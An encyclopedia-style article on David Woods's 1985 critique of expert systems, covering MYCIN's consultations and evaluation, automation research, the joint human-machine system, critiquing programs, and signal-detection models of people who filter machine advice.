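# David Woods's 1985 critique of expert systems: "Cognitive Technologies" and the joint human-machine system

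## Expert systems and their users before 1985

*Cognitive Technologies*, a short critique of expert systems by the American psychologist David D. Woods, appeared in *AI Magazine* in the winter of 1985. Expert systems were computer programs of the 1970s and 1980s that solved problems in a narrow field, usually with if-then rules that programmers drew from human specialists. Woods argued that developers tried to build machines that could reach good answers alone, and left users to supply the data and reject bad answers. He wanted designers to plan for the person and the machine together and to judge them by their joint performance.

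Woods's argument grew out of two areas of research. In medical computing, a program called MYCIN had matched specialists in a blind test, but its builders were still wondering how to get physicians to use such programs. In studies of power stations, steel mills and aircraft, psychologists and engineers had observed what happens to operators once automatic equipment does most of the work.

### A consultation with MYCIN

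Researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on antibiotics, first for blood infections and later for meningitis. Doctors must often treat such patients before the laboratory has identified the organism, so they have to weigh many small clues. MYCIN stored its medical knowledge as several hundred rules, each linking a set of conditions to a conclusion, with a number for how strongly the conditions supported it.

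MYCIN works backwards from its goal. Its top-level rule is, in effect, to find the organisms that need treatment and then choose the best drugs against them. To satisfy that rule, it searches for rules with conclusions about organisms, then for rules that would establish the conditions of those rules, and so on. It prompts the user for any fact it needs that its rules cannot supply.

The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* records a 1978 session about a 34-year-old man whom Stanford physicians had treated without MYCIN's help. The session opens with the patient's name, age, sex and race, followed by tables of laboratory cultures. A sample of his spinal fluid was still in the laboratory, and the stained smear had shown no organism. Once the user confirms headache and abnormal neurological signs, MYCIN classifies the case as meningitis. About twenty questions follow, on chest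 X-rays, tuberculosis, rashes, alcohol, crowded housing and blood counts. The user may answer "unknown" or attach a certainty from 1 to 10 to any reply.

Question 35 in the MYCIN session is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The user types WHY, and MYCIN prints the rule behind the question, number 545. Five of the rule's six conditions already hold: the infection is meningitis, the stain showed no organisms, the infection is bacterial, the patient has had no neurosurgery, and the patient is more than ten days old. If the sixth also holds, the rule supports several organisms, among them *E. coli* with a strength of 0.75 and *Klebsiella* with 0.5. The user then types HOW to learn how MYCIN concluded that the infection is bacterial, and MYCIN lists seven rule numbers with a strength beside each. The user then answers yes to question 35.

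MYCIN multiplies the strength of a rule by the certainty of its least certain condition. Here the rule's strength was 0.75 and its least certain condition, that the infection is bacterial, had a certainty of 0.98, which gives 0.735. The program later displayed 0.74 for *E. coli* under this rule. When two rules support the same conclusion with strengths *a* and *b*, the combined value is *a* + *b*(1 − *a*), so two rules at 0.5 give 0.75. The result measures strength of support, not probability.

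After the user answers a few more questions, MYCIN lists four organisms that treatment should cover. It then prompts for allergies, kidney function and weight, and recommends ampicillin with gentamicin, dosed for a 70-kilogram man. The user requests the next best choice and excludes ampicillin. MYCIN recommends gentamicin with penicillin and rates the two regimens as equivalent.

A physician using MYCIN could change an earlier answer, question the program afterwards in simple English, and enter a different regimen to compare with MYCIN's. But the program set the order of the consultation, and none of its 43 numbered prompts was for the physician's own diagnosis or intended prescription.

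### The evaluation of 1979

An earlier trial of MYCIN's advice on blood infections had given encouraging results, but they were hard to interpret because the judges knew which recommendations came from the program and disagreed among themselves about the best treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) therefore ran a blind comparison, described in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* and first published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* as *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*.

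A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis from the records of a county hospital. The selection had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial disease. The team wrote a summary of each case up to the point of treatment and ran MYCIN on the summaries alone. Five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student prescribed from the same summaries, with any reference books they liked and no time limit. The treatment each patient had actually received was the tenth prescription for that case.

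Eight specialists from other institutions then graded all 100 prescriptions, presented in random order and a uniform format, without knowing that a computer had produced some of them. For each case, the specialists first wrote down their own treatment, then marked every prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The table gives the scores that Yu and colleagues reported, with the first two grades counted as acceptable.

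| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to a majority of graders, out of 10 | Cases with a treatable organism left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
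| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, though only by two ratings out of eighty. The differences among all those rated were larger than chance would explain (F = 3.29, p < 0.01), but that test includes the student, who came last, and does not show that MYCIN beat the best of the faculty. The scores do support rough equality with good specialists, at least on ten hard cases. Yu and colleagues called the small number of cases their main limitation, and added that several hundred other cases had confirmed the program's competence.

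A score of 65% is also hard to interpret because the specialists often rejected one another's preferences. In the three cases where MYCIN did not get majority approval, it had recommended penicillin alone, and at least half of the graders wanted two drugs.

Woods cites this evaluation as an example of the standard that builders set themselves, a machine whose solutions are "usually" correct. MYCIN did well by that standard, but the evaluation tested the program alone. It was given prepared summaries, and graders marked its prescriptions. No physician read MYCIN's advice and then decided what to give a patient, so the scores provide no evidence about whether physicians prescribe better with MYCIN or would notice when the program was wrong.

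### Acceptance as a separate problem

The builders knew they had not answered such questions. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) described MYCIN as a program in a research setting that needed further evaluation before routine clinical use. In 1979 Yu and colleagues still listed its acceptability to physicians, its effect on patient care, its cost and its legal implications as open questions. Edward Shortliffe, MYCIN's principal developer, subtitled a 1982 article "Good advice is not enough". A year later Curtis Langlotz and Shortliffe wrote, in a line that Woods quotes, that "excellent decision making performance does not guarantee user acceptance".

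Accepting a program, in this usage, means adopting its solution. The builders therefore had to make the advice good and also get physicians to follow it, and they looked for ways to encourage physicians to follow the advice without changing the advice itself. Woods reports that Langlotz and Shortliffe proposed putting other useful functions on the same computer, such as data-entry forms and the automatic production of standard reports. Physicians who used the computer for paperwork might then also use its advice. In a 1983 Stanford report, Benoit Mulsant and David Servan-Schreiber suggested that physicians should be able to enter the facts they thought important even if the program didn't use them.

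The builders reasonably tested the advice first, since a program that gives bad advice does not deserve acceptance. They also worked on explanation, with WHY and HOW commands that let a physician inspect the rules behind a question. They did not simply blame conservative doctors, since Langlotz and Shortliffe also worked on a program that would comment on the physician's own plan. But their assumption that advice and acceptance are independent is weak. A physician might decline to use a program because of the way it works with its user, and Woods would take such reluctance as a symptom of faulty design.

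### The people who supervise machines

Operators in industry had less choice about whether to use their machines. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) describes supervisory control, in which a computer stands between the operator and the process and controls the process from moment to moment. The operator plans, gives the computer commands, monitors how it carries them out, notices when it fails or finishes, steps in during emergencies, and learns from the experience. By the early 1980s, supervisory control was common in power stations and cockpits.

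Research on how people work with machines is older than expert systems. *Cognitive engineering research at Risø from 1962–1979* (2001) traces how the Electronics Department of Denmark's Risø National Laboratory introduced an experimental digital console in a nuclear research reactor and studied professional operators at work. In 1976 British Steel and the Dutch steelmaker Hoogovens produced a report on human factors in an automated rolling mill. Woods cites it on the harm done when the machine controls the interaction, and on the difficulty of keeping up the skill to take over when automation breaks down. He also takes from it a case of automation whose designers had not dealt with the operator's new role as supervisor.

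The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, made the subject urgent in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. The operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling. According to Flach (2017), in *Engineering 'Cognitive Systems'*, the accident partly motivated the work of Jens Rasmussen, a control engineer at Risø. Rasmussen reasoned that automatic systems would eventually meet situations their designers had not foreseen, and that operators would then have to diagnose the problem and improvise.

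*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why people are badly placed to supervise an automatic system. A designer who regards operators as unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves them an arbitrary collection of tasks, including watching the system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice, and a sense of what the process is doing at the moment. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour early to acquire that sense. Watching is also difficult, since vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens.

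The argument most relevant to expert systems concerns how operators check a computer's decisions. If engineers install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, faster and using more factors, the operator cannot verify each decision in time and can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. But if the operator's judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, there is little reason to trust it to overrule the computer. Bainbridge called such checking "an impossible task". The proposed remedies included making the computer decide by methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient, and giving operators regular practice, either through a short period of hands-on control in every shift or on a simulator.

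*Ironies of Automation* is a short review with no new experiment, and some of its evidence is thin. For example, it relies on a conference talk for the finding that operators performed worse with computer help, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. Not all of the review applies to a program like MYCIN, which physicians consult when needed and do not have to monitor continuously. But the problem of checking the computer does apply, and is especially serious, because Yu and colleagues expected MYCIN to be most valuable to physicians with limited experience of the infection in question, who are the least able to tell when it is wrong.

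Sheridan noted that the first expert systems dealt with decisions that allowed time for thought, such as medical diagnosis, prospecting for minerals and configuring computers. By March 1984 there were plans to put them into nuclear power plants and into systems for handling gas-well blowouts, where users would face time pressure and danger.

### Woods, Hollnagel and the joint system

Woods worked on nuclear control rooms before turning to expert systems. After a doctorate at Purdue University on perception and attention, he joined the Westinghouse Research and Development Center in Pittsburgh in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. Westinghouse built nuclear reactors, and Woods worked on the interfaces that operators use to monitor a plant. In 1982 he and two colleagues completed an evaluation of safety parameter displays, screens that gather a reactor's most important safety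 readings in one place. He later cited a 1984 paper on operators in emergencies when describing the tendency to hold on to a first assessment of what the plant is doing.

Woods and the Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel had by then proposed a general framework in *Cognitive systems engineering* (1983, republished in 1999). They objected to the habit of analysing people and machines as separate mechanical parts. An operator works with a mental model of the machine. The machine also embodies an image of its operator, because its design presupposes what the user knows and will do. The designer must make that image fit the real user's thinking as well as the user's hands and eyes.

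The central term is *cognitive system*, which Hollnagel and Woods, as quoted by Flach, defined as a system that acts towards goals, manipulates symbols, and uses knowledge of itself and its surroundings to plan and change what it does. In 1985 Woods defined it more briefly, without mentioning symbols, as a system that pursues goals by using knowledge about itself and its environment to monitor, plan and modify its actions. It responds to incoming data, and its own concepts also guide what it looks for. People are plainly cognitive systems. Hollnagel and Woods more cautiously called machines "potentially if not actually" cognitive systems, but had no doubt that a person and machine "regarded as a whole" formed one.

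That whole is the *joint cognitive system*, a person and a machine treated as one system and judged by their combined performance. Flach compares it to a sports team, which is more than a collection of players, and holds that no study of the separate parts will reveal how well the whole thinks. Even if that is too strong, good separate scores for a physician and a program are not enough to predict how well the physician will do with the program's advice on the screen. Finding out requires measuring the person alone, the machine alone and the two together, and the MYCIN evaluation of 1979 had measured only the first two.

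## What the 1985 article argued

Woods makes the case with a *hypothetical consultant*, a program whose designers care mainly about correct answers. The user starts a session, and the program controls which data the user enters. It then offers a solution, perhaps as a list of possibilities ranked by likelihood. The user may be able to request an explanation, usually a justification of the solution, and must then act on the solution or override it.

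The article's only figure shows the machine expert at the top, the environment at the bottom and the person between them in two roles. The person supplies the facts the machine needs, as *data gatherer*, and lets good solutions through and stops bad ones, as *solution filter*. Designers usually leave collecting facts and carrying out decisions to the user instead of automating these jobs, so the person becomes the machine's interface to the world.

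In a footnote, Woods leaves readers to judge how typical the consultant is of real programs, adding only that people had built expert systems this way and that commercial pressure favoured more of them. MYCIN fits the description fairly well, since it set the order of questions and never prompted for the physician's own plan. But the article analyses one design rather than surveying the field, so each criticism applies to a real program only as far as the program shares that design.

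### Control of the exchange

The consultant's first fault is that the machine controls the interaction. Woods says human factors research had shown that such control can seriously harm both the user and the performance of the whole system. He cites a study of job stress among people working at video displays, an article on computer-mediated work and the report on the automated rolling mill. None of them concerns expert systems, so he infers the point from other kinds of work.

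Woods quotes A. Finegold on a closer example, programs that design integrated circuits. An experienced engineer must either let the program do the whole job or do it all by hand. If the program finishes with five wires unconnected, the engineer has to fix the circuit without knowing why the program placed the parts where it did or why it could not connect the rest. The engineer must then rethink the problem from the beginning, so the program saves very little work even though it completed nearly all of the design. The engineer can at least see the unconnected wires, whereas a physician who receives a wrong drug recommendation sees a complete answer that may look just like a right one.

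When users refuse a program's advice, Woods very often blames poor "cognitive coupling", a bad fit between the human and machine parts of the system, rather than the users. As an example of how far designers would go to win acceptance, he cites letting physicians enter facts that the program does not use. The example comes from Mulsant and Servan-Schreiber's *Knowledge Engineering* (1983), which describes Blue-Box, a program that advised on treating depression. The two, both medical students, built it during a two-month hospital placement with help from three psychiatric residents. They used EMYCIN, which is MYCIN's reasoning machinery without its medical rules. They decided that ward staff would consider the program intelligent only if it requested facts in the customary medical order and accepted whatever facts the physician thought important. The residents were willing to type in accurate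 details that they knew the program would not use.

Woods quotes the students accurately but is a little hard on them. They started from a view close to his, that technical performance was not enough and that part of the problem was how developers conceived and built the programs. They proposed letting physicians build their own programs, so that the physicians would not feel they were losing control. With the finished program, the user still had to answer more than thirty questions before it issued its recommendations.

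The sample consultation in Mulsant and Servan-Schreiber also illustrates the next fault, which concerns confidence scores. The patient is a 60-year-old man with psychotic symptoms and a family history of suicide. Blue-Box recommends admission to hospital with a score of .48, the antidepressant maprotiline with .44, the antipsychotic haloperidol with .43, and keeping electroconvulsive therapy in mind with .4. Woods objects that the methods behind such scores usually produce an *ordinal* scale, which only ranks the options, like finishing places in a race. Programs often display the scores as if they were on an *interval* scale, where equal gaps mean equal differences, as with temperatures. A user could easily take the gap between .48 and .43 to mean something that the calculation does not support.

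Even with a sound scale, the user would still have to make a decision. Woods asks whether the machine's "solution" is the most likely option or the best one once the consequences are weighed. He also asks what a user should do if several options score high or none does. For a patient who may be suicidal, the harm from wrongly sending him home matters as much as the strength of the evidence for admitting him.

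### Responsibility without authority

The user is responsible for the outcome and can in principle overrule the machine. Woods doubts that this authority is real, because in practice the user can only accept or reject the machine's solution. He calls the result a *responsibility-authority double bind* and expects users to respond in one of two ways. Some will always reject the output, finding or inventing reasons to call the machine unreliable if necessary. Others will leave the decision to the machine, because the consequences of overruling it and being wrong would be too serious for them.

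People who refer a problem to a human specialist generally avoid the bind because they hand over responsibility and authority together. Woods reports that researchers had observed the bind with industrial automation and non-AI decision aids, but he offers no case involving an expert system.

Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, returned to the double bind in a report on accidents and the people whom investigators blame for them. An investigator who knows how a case ended can find the practitioner wrong in any of three ways:

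- The practitioner did not follow the machine's solution, and it was correct.
- The practitioner followed the machine's solution, and it was inadequate.
- The practitioner rightly distrusted the machine's solution but then failed to handle the problem without it.

The practitioner had to decide without knowing the outcome. Woods and colleagues argue that calling the output "advice" does not help, because the machine has already taken effective authority by controlling how the problem is solved. Someone who works without a machine could also face the third charge, but not the first. A correct recommendation that the physician declined is evidence against the physician that would not exist if the program had never run.

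The fullest example in Woods and colleagues comes from Hirschhorn's 1993 study of a nuclear power plant. After the Three Mile Island accident, its managers ordered staff to follow all written procedures exactly. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradictory, and situations arose that their writers had not anticipated. Workers were in the wrong whether they departed from a bad procedure or followed it and the job went badly. Licensed staff could face personal fines, and waiting for formal permission to deviate slowed the work. Workers responded with what Hirschhorn called a "covert work system", which one of them described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said".

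The orders in that plant were on paper, and no expert system was involved. The case therefore supports the general claim that separating responsibility from authority causes trouble, but gives little evidence of how often computer advice has this effect. It also suggests that an employer's rules can matter as much as the design of the program. A hospital that never punished a reasoned override would reduce the problem without changing the program. Woods and colleagues describe the research on the subject as "limited but consistent".

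### Filtering, skill and second opinions

Woods writes that "very little is known" about how well people filter another decision maker's solutions. He asks how much expertise a user needs to recognise a wrong answer, or a case beyond the machine's competence, and whether deeper explanations would help. Users might also rely on cruder signs, such as an answer that looks odd for the type of problem, or remembering that the machine usually fails in this situation. He suggests treating filtering as a signal detection task, which distinguishes between how well a person can tell right solutions from wrong ones and how much evidence they need before rejecting one.

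Builders of expert systems relied on specialists and programmers to notice and correct the program's errors during development. After release, this work fell to users, who might know much less about the subject and the program.

Explanations might help these users, but Woods had seen commercial developers hesitate to provide them. Their explanations consisted of the rules that led to a solution, and a competitor who collected enough of these rules could build a similar product. Some developers of diagnostic programs also feared that good explanations would make users skilled enough to leave and compete with the company. Woods offers these as anecdotes and names no firms, but they show why a program might explain less to its users than its research prototype did.

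Filtering also takes expertise. Woods extends the worry about operators' fading manual skills to their thinking, arguing that someone who no longer works through diagnoses may lose the ability to judge one. He supports this by quoting a 1981 report by the Council for Science and Society on the importance of "the interplay between knowledge and its regular practical exercise". The quotation is an opinion, and Woods cites no measurement of anyone losing diagnostic skill through using an expert system. Such evidence would have been hard to find in medicine because, as Mulsant and Servan-Schreiber observed, most medical expert systems had never been used outside the laboratory.

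A person can keep in practice and check the machine by solving each case independently and then comparing answers. Woods objects that this leaves the double bind in place and produces a *redundant* joint system instead of a *diverse* one. The terms come from equipment reliability, where a redundant design has two components that do the same job and a diverse design combines components that contribute in different ways. He leaves open which would be more reliable overall, though he later lists the overuse of redundant designs among the errors of system builders.

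A simple calculation shows the limits of a second solution. Suppose that a physician and a program are each right in 80% of cases and that their errors are independent. Both are right in 64% of cases, both are wrong in 4%, and exactly one is right in 32%. If the physician picks the right answer in a fraction *r* of that last group, the pair is right in 0.64 + 0.32*r* of all cases. If *r* is one half, the pair is right in 80% of cases, the same as either alone. Comparing answers alerts the physician to cases that need more thought, but it improves accuracy only if the physician then picks the right answer in more than half of the cases where only one is right. And if the physician and the program tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is less reassuring.

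### What a good adviser does

The builders of expert systems saw a consultant as someone who solves problems beyond the skill of the person who brings them. Woods's remedy starts from a consultant who is more like a member of staff, a source of information for a person who stays in charge.

Woods therefore argues that designers should begin with the problem, by finding out what makes people do a job well or badly. He considers it a mistake to conclude that a machine must make the diagnoses just because experts diagnose less well than one would like. The right tool depends on what causes the difficulty. If the cause is a dangerous environment, he accepts an automated decision system. If people are inconsistent or forget things, a redundant second solver may be appropriate. If they overlook important readings among many others, they need help focusing on the relevant data.

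Operators may fix on an early explanation of an emergency. Woods asks whether a machine that offers its own explanation would widen their search or narrow it further, but he does not answer the question. A designer who does not find out risks what Woods calls an "error of the third kind", which means solving the wrong problem.

Woods takes his evidence about good advice from studies of human advisers. In 1980 J. L. Alty and M. J. Coombs published two papers on the advisory services available to university computer users. As Woods reports their findings, the adviser dominated the unsatisfactory meetings, asking for specific facts, thinking the problem over and presenting a solution with little explanation of how it was reached. The solution usually worked, but often for a problem that was only similar to the user's real one. In the more successful meetings, an experienced computer user with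 a task to complete consulted a specialist in the local system. The two shared control, worked out together which facts mattered, and each went into the other's field to define the problem better.

The unsatisfactory meetings closely resemble a session with the hypothetical consultant. In the successful meetings, users shared control, but they also already knew a good deal about computers, which may have made both shared control and success easier. Woods's comparison therefore cannot show that a novice would do better with an adviser who gave up control.

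Woods concludes from the studies that person and machine usually have partial, overlapping expertise. He calls the assumption that the user is incompetent "almost always unwarranted". This claim is probably too strong, since MYCIN's evaluators expected it to be most valuable to physicians with little experience of the infection. But even those physicians had examined the patient, which MYCIN could not do.

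In Woods's view, an adviser who works with a partial expert has to answer questions about the user's plan, such as what would happen if the user did *x*, whether *x* has side effects, how *x* and *y* interact, what must be in place before *x*, and what will need attention afterwards. MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands, by contrast, explained the program's reasoning. MYCIN also let users compare another drug regimen with the one it recommended, which was a small step towards the help he had in mind.

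### Critics and displays

Woods names two kinds of program that could give this help. One is the *critiquing system*, which comments on the user's own solution instead of offering one first. Gertner (1994), in *Critiquing*, describes the early examples. ATTENDING, the first to be called a critiquing system, reviewed plans for anaesthesia before surgery. Its developer, Perry Miller, wanted to help in fields where competent doctors differ and often no single plan is correct. ATTENDING stored the choices in an anaesthetic plan as a hierarchical network, with links to the risks that particular medical problems bring. It used this network to evaluate the user's plan, then printed a prose critique that discussed risks, suggested alternatives and confirmed acceptable choices.

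ONCOCIN, a Stanford program for cancer treatment, began as an ordinary consultant. Physicians who tried it disliked having to justify themselves every time they overrode it. According to Gertner, the developers responded with a version that forms its own plan but waits for the physician's, compares the two step by step, and lists the significant differences. The physician can then ask for the reasoning behind each. Gertner considers this procedure awkward and time-consuming, though perhaps acceptable in a consultation before treatment begins.

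Woods cites Langlotz and Shortliffe's 1983 paper on adapting a consultation program to critique plans as a step in the right direction, although earlier in the article he cites it as an example of treating acceptance as the user's problem. The builders he criticised were evidently already changing their approach, so the hypothetical consultant does not fairly represent everything the Stanford group did. But ONCOCIN's history also supports his diagnosis, because physicians objected to how the program handled disagreement and the developers had to change the interaction itself.

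The new ONCOCIN and the physician each still solve the whole case. By Woods's distinction, this looks like a redundant design in which the program compares the two solutions. Its advantage is that the physician thinks first and then has to consider only the differences. Some later critiquing programs don't produce their own solution. JANUS, a program for designing kitchens, checks the user's layout against building codes, safety standards and functional preferences, and displays a message when the layout breaks a rule. Gertner argues that this suits fields where most choices are a matter of preference. In medicine some plans are clearly better than others, so it makes sense for a critiquing program to work out its own plan for comparison.

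The other proposal is to put the knowledge into a graphic display of the domain or a *direct manipulation* system, where users act on objects on the screen instead of typing commands. Woods compares such a display to a looking glass through which the user views the problem. Like a critic, it should warn of missing prerequisites, remind the user of relevant information and show possible side effects. He cites work on these systems but describes no example, and the article does not make clear how a picture would show, for example, that two drugs interact badly.

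### A test for the whole

Woods would judge any of these designs by whether the person and machine together perform better than either could alone. He expects the hypothetical consultant to fail this test, since the pair is unlikely to outperform the machine alone and may do worse. He bases this prediction on mathematical models of automatic monitors and the people who respond to them, not on trials of expert systems.

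The standard is demanding. A hospital might reasonably buy a program that improves its physicians' decisions even if the program would do better without them. Where the program is much better than the person, the person may add most by rarely intervening. Gertner reports a comparison for TraumAID, a program that plans the care of patients with penetrating wounds to the chest and abdomen. Expert judges rated the care patients actually received as unacceptable in 14 of 97 cases, and TraumAID's plans in 4.

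Gertner nevertheless proposed to turn TraumAID into a critic, because it was unreasonable to expect physicians to abandon their own judgement, and they needed to consult the program only if something was wrong with their plan. A critic might prevent many of the 14 failures, but physicians might ignore it, or it might lead them to give up good plans. Separate ratings cannot show which would happen.

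## Models and experiments that tested the argument, 1985 to 1999

The models behind Woods's prediction treat the machine and the person as two decision makers in series. An automatic monitor watches a process and decides whether something is wrong. When it raises an alarm, a person examines the monitor's evidence and the original data, confirms or rejects the alarm, and decides what to do. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, had in mind automated factories, cockpits and power plant control rooms. Woods's warning that the person and machine together may do worse than the machine alone came from a second 1985 paper, by D. E. Robinson and R. D. Sorkin. In their model, the person uses a "contingent criterion", demanding more or less evidence depending on what the machine has reported.

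Both papers use signal detection theory, which describes how well an observer picks out a signal from noise. The same reading can come from a faulty process or a healthy one, and *sensitivity* is the observer's ability to tell the two apart. If the readings from faulty and healthy processes form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, sensitivity is the distance between their peaks, measured in standard deviations and written *d′*. The *response criterion* is the strength of evidence that the observer requires before reporting a fault. With a lower criterion, the observer catches more faults but also raises more false alarms. To catch more faults without raising more false alarms, the observer needs greater sensitivity.

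For the user of an expert system, the "fault" is a wrong answer from the machine, and reporting it means rejecting the answer. Someone who rejects a false alarm already has the right answer, that the process is healthy, but a physician who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the right one.

### When filtering helps

An invented example shows how a competent person can lower the accuracy of a good machine. Suppose the machine is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a person who rejects its answer then gets the case right 60% of the time. The table compares the machine working alone with three people who filter its answers.

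| Who decides | Wrong answers rejected, out of 100 | Right answers rejected, out of 900 | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Person who rejects readily | 50 (50%) | 135 (15%) | 87.6% |
| Same sensitivity, stricter criterion | 15.4 (15.4%) | 18 (2%) | 90.2% |
| Better sensitivity | 50 (50%) | 18 (2%) | 92.3% |

The person who readily rejects the machine's answers catches half of its mistakes but also rejects 135 right answers, because the machine gives far more right answers than wrong ones. Of the 185 rejected cases, the person gets 111 right. With the 765 right answers the person accepted, the total is 876, which is 24 fewer than the machine would have got right alone.

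The balance depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the machine's accuracy, *q* the person's accuracy after a rejection, *h* the share of wrong answers that the person rejects and *f* the share of right answers that the person rejects. Joint accuracy is then

*p* + *q*(1 − *p*)*h* − (1 − *q*)*pf*.

The second term is the gain from catching mistakes and the third is the loss from discarding good answers. With the figures above, filtering helps only if *h* is more than six times *f*. The person who rejects readily has a ratio of 3.3, and the stricter criterion raises it to 7.7.

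If the machine were right in 99% of cases, the ratio would have to exceed 66. A more accurate machine is therefore harder to improve by filtering, because almost all the answers the user rejects are right. The required ratio also rises when the user is a poor problem solver. If the machine is right in 90% of cases but the user gets only 20% of rejected cases right, *h* must be more than 36 times *f*. This quantifies Bainbridge's doubt about asking people to overrule a computer that makes better decisions than they do.

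The stricter criterion in the table is close to the best possible for someone with that sensitivity, and it adds only 0.2 percentage points to the machine's accuracy. Telling users to trust the machine more would therefore prevent the loss in this example but produce almost no gain. A larger gain requires users who are better at recognising wrong answers, or at solving the cases they take back. Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. If the machine's mistakes were much more dangerous than the person's, rejecting its answers readily could be the right policy despite the lower accuracy.

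### The machine's own criterion

Woods drew three conclusions from the series models. The person and machine together can do much better or much worse than the machine alone, depending mainly on the machine's criterion, the person's workload and how the person monitors. The machine's output is more useful as evidence for the person's decision than as a solution to accept or reject. The value of this evidence falls quickly if the machine is biased for or against reporting an event, even if its sensitivity is high.

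Designers usually chose the criterion that gave the automatic monitor the best detection and false alarm rates on its own. Sorkin and Woods showed that this criterion is not best for the monitor and operator together, and that a pair may be limited to a narrow range of detection and error rates. They concluded that designers could achieve large gains by adjusting the monitor to suit the operator's workload, without making it more sensitive.

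To see why, suppose a monitor with a *d′* of 3 makes 10,000 checks, and a fault is present in 100 of them. The table shows the results at three settings of the monitor's criterion.

| Criterion | Faults caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 3,054 | 3% |
| Middle | 93 | 661 | 12% |
| High | 69 | 61 | 53% |

Judged by its own error rates, the monitor does best at the middle setting, where it is right about 93% of faulty states and 93% of healthy ones. But the operator would have to investigate more than 750 alarms, about seven in eight of them false. An operator with plenty of time might prefer the low setting, which misses almost no faults, since careful checking could remove the false alarms. A busy operator might start to ignore alarms at either of these settings and do better with the high one. Bias also weakens the evidence an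 alarm provides. At the low setting, an alarm raises the chance of a fault only from 1% to 3%, although the monitor's sensitivity is the same in every row.

In Sorkin and Woods's model, the noise in the machine's evidence can also be correlated with the noise in the person's. If both rely on the same faulty sensor, the person is likely to repeat the machine's mistake. The person contributes more when some of their evidence comes from another source, such as a physician's own examination of the patient. This is the mathematical counterpart of Woods's preference for diverse systems over redundant ones.

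If the machine's output is evidence, a designer might display how strong that evidence is instead of a bare alarm. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested this idea in 1988 with likelihood alarm displays, which indicate how probable a signal is. People performed a tracking task while judging whether four displayed numbers came from a "signal" condition. A simulated monitoring system alerted them to the likelihood of a signal. The researchers concluded that automatic monitoring could improve performance on both tasks, and that likelihood displays could help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their attentional load. The graded alarm, however, improved decisions about the signal only when tracking was difficult, and had no effect on the tracking itself.

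A later study gave graded alarms less support. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, had student pilots keep a cursor on target while watching a small traffic display for aircraft on a collision course. The first of two experiments, with twelve pilots, compared a two-level alarm, which either reported a conflict or stayed silent, with a three-level alarm that added a warning for doubtful cases. The three-level alarm shortened response times when tracking was easy but lengthened them when it was hard. It gave no overall advantage across the two experiments.

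Wickens and Colcombe also varied the alarm's criterion. The neutral version missed 10 of 46 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms, while the more alarm-prone version missed 4 and gave 16. Pilots complied less with the alarm-prone version, as one would expect after repeated false alarms, but with it they judged conflicts more accurately and tracked better.

This seems to contradict the lesson Wickens and Colcombe took from Sorkin and Woods, that a person and an alarm together outperform the person alone only when false alarms are fairly rare. The frequency of conflicts may explain the difference. More than half of the aircraft in these conditions were real conflicts, so even the alarm-prone version was right in 42 of its 58 alarms. Hazards are much rarer in actual operations, and in some air traffic control systems well over half of the alarms may be false. The experiment supports choosing the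 alarm's criterion with the operator's other work in mind, but the criterion that worked best in a cockpit simulation may work poorly in a control room.

### Technicians and a brittle adviser

The alarm studies tested how people respond to a signal. In *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) watched technicians diagnose faults in equipment with the help of an expert system, which was much closer to the hypothetical consultant.

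The system ran the session by question and answer. Woods and colleagues later summarised the result as "very brittle in the face of complicating factors". By brittleness they meant that it is hard to design such a system to cope with new situations, adapt to special conditions, or recover from errors, whether the user follows an instruction incorrectly or the instruction itself is wrong. For example, a technician who misreads a meter may send the program down a branch of questions unrelated to the fault. The program has no information except the technician's answer, so a person has to notice that the questions no longer make sense.

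Technicians who took an active part coped better with such trouble than those who simply carried out the program's requests. They used their own understanding of the equipment to work out the purpose of unclear instructions and to steer the program away from unproductive lines of questions. This is a problem for a design that gives the person only the job of gathering data, because the success of the sessions depended partly on technicians doing more than that.

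The study provides direct evidence for Woods's account of what can go wrong, using a real expert system and people with relevant skills. But it covered only one kind of aid, so it doesn't show how the same technicians would have done with a critic. Woods was also one of the investigators, so the study is not an independent test of his argument.

Similar failures occur without a computer. Woods and colleagues describe studies of nuclear operators who used paper instructions in simulated and actual accidents. Some operators kept to the instructions after circumstances had changed. Others saw that the standard response would not work but adapted it badly, for instance by missing a side effect. Users of an expert system that directs them step by step can make both kinds of error. The brittleness therefore comes from relying on instructions that people follow by rote. An expert system makes this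 worse only if it hides more of the problem than a paper procedure would.

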